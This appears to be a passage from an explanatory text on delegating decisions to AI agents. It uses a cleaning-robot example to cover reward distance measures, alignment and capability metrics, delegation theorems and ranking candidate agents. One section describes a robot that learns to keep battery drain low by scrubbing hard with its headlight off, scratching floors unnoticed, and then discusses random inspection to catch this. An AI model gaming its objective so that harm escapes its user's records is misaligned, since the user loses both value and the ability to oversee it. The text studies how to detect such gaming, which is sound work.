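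An aligned reward can still work when the robot's brush wears down, but not when the robot moves to a house with more wood, a move that none of its features reveals. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards that lead an agent along the same route in a grid world where it never slips. When slipping is likely, the best policy for one of them takes a detour away from a cliff. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, so it can reveal the difference before the floor becomes slippery.

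**Features the agent has learned to influence.** After the robot learns to keep its battery drain low by scrubbing hard with the headlight off, one in five slow-drain floors has a scratch, compared with none in the original trials. Inspecting 14 of these floors would give about a 96% chance of finding at least one scratch. The old records wouldn't reveal the change.

The user can catch all three kinds of change by inspecting floors at random. If they inspect a tenth of the floors, each scratched floor has a one-in-ten chance of being inspected, so on average the robot scratches ten floors by the time the user finds one, and the user loses 300. This average is the same whether scratches are common or rare. Inspecting half the floors reduces it to two scratched floors and a loss of 60.

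### Separating alignment from capability

After the tests, the user still has to decide whether to let the robot do the job. If the robot's behaviour scores poorly, the remedy depends on whether its reward doesn't match the user's utility or the robot is bad at earning that reward.

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) define separate measures of an agent's alignment and capability for games in which several users each have an agent acting for them. To measure alignment, they shift and scale the agent's and user's utilities to a common standard, then take 1 minus half the distance between them, much as STARC does for rewards. The result ranges from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. An agent's capability is the share of the achievable range of its own utility that it obtains. An agent that always makes the best choice by its own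 utility has a capability of 1, however bad that choice is for the user.

For the cleaning robot choosing between gentle and hard scrubbing, the user's expected utility is:

| Reward | Best choice (capability 1) | Random choice (capability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned (alignment 1) | 6 | 4.5 |
| Clean floors only (alignment 0) | 3 | 4.5 |

Greater capability helps the user in the first row but hurts them in the second. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the two measures are independent, so an agent can have any combination of them. They also prove that these measures, together with measures of cooperation, give an upper bound on how much the users can lose.

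Cooperation matters because agents that each serve their own user perfectly can still do badly together. In one example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. Each gets more utility from the autobahn even when the other car is on it, so both take it, and their average utility is lower than if they had taken different roads.

In simulated games, alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. A sample of outcomes, with each party's utility for them, is enough to compare their preferences. Judging capability requires knowing what else the agent could have achieved, and an agent that always acts the same way may never reveal that.

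### Delegating every decision or only some

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a user would be willing to delegate any decision, whatever it is, to an agent. A 2021 theorem by Dorst and colleagues shows that if the two share the same values, the user must have total trust in the agent. This means that whenever the user learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the user comes to expect that too.

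Herrmann and colleagues extend this to agents with different values. They prove that delegating every decision is rational only if the agent would share all the strict preferences between acts that the user would have after learning the agent's beliefs and values. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that acts can be combined, with one applying in some situations and another in the rest.

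Splicing makes the condition very strict. Suppose that in one rare situation the user would prefer gentle scrubbing and the robot prefers hard scrubbing. Someone could then construct a job with two options that differ only in that situation, with gentle scrubbing in one and hard scrubbing in the other. The robot would choose hard scrubbing, so the user shouldn't delegate that job. The condition closely resembles functional alignment applied to every job anyone could construct.

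Few users need an agent for every possible job. In another example, the user can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and thinks rain is 50% likely. The agent estimates either 60% or 40%, but it is underconfident: rain is certain when it estimates 60% and impossible when it estimates 40%. At a price of 0.5, the agent buys only when it will rain, which gains the user 0.25 on average. At a price of 0.9, the agent never buys, even when rain is certain. A user who knew the agent's estimate was 60% would buy the ticket, but a user deciding alone would not. At any price, delegating is at least as good for the user as deciding alone.

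An agent can also be worth using because it has access to better opportunities. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a person who has access to three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67, and who opens a box unless its average is negative. An agent with the same beliefs and values also has access to two more boxes, which average 2.5 and 5. If each available box is equally likely to come up, the person averages 0.67 and the agent 1.9. The person could pay the agent a fee of 1 and still average more than they would alone.

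Herrmann and colleagues compare such cases with a score that adds up the losses from wrong decisions and subtracts the gains from right ones, so lower scores are better. The person scores −0.11 and the agent −1.57. But the score counts a missed win as a loss, even when declining was sensible. Turning down an even chance of winning 10 or losing 12 adds 5 to an agent's score, though its user is no worse off than before. When two agents face different opportunities, the one that earns the user less can therefore get the better score, a problem that comparing average payoffs avoids.

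### Ranking the candidates

Shapiro and Shachter ended their 2002 paper with distinctions meant to let a principal rank agents by the expected quality of their behaviour. Herrmann and colleagues' rule for several agents has the same aim. It is to estimate how well each agent would do on the jobs it would actually face and choose the best. The comparison below uses the user's expected utility to measure four cleaning robots in two houses where hard scrubbing scratches wood 40% of the time and never scratches tile.

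| Robot | Half the floors are wood | One floor in ten is wood |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the floor type, aligned reward | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Can't see it, penalty of 6 for a hard scrub | 6 | 6 |
| Can't see it, chooses at random | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Can't see it, rewarded only for clean floors | 3 | 7.8 |

The robot that sees the floor type is best in both houses, so the user can choose it without knowing where it will work. The other three rank in a different order in each house, so ranking them requires knowing which house the robot will work in, or how likely each house is. In the house with little wood, the robot whose penalty for scratches was right for the other house does worse than the robot with no penalty, and worse even than random scrubbing.

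A user can also learn the ranking by trying the candidates. Herrmann and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses between options and gradually favours those with the best results. In their simulations, a standard method correctly learned whether to delegate as long as payoffs didn't vary too much. They warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Even for floors, trial and error is slow, because chance scratches can hide the difference between candidates. One extra scratch in ten floors lowers a robot's average by 3, which is the difference between gentle and hard scrubbing in the half-wood house.
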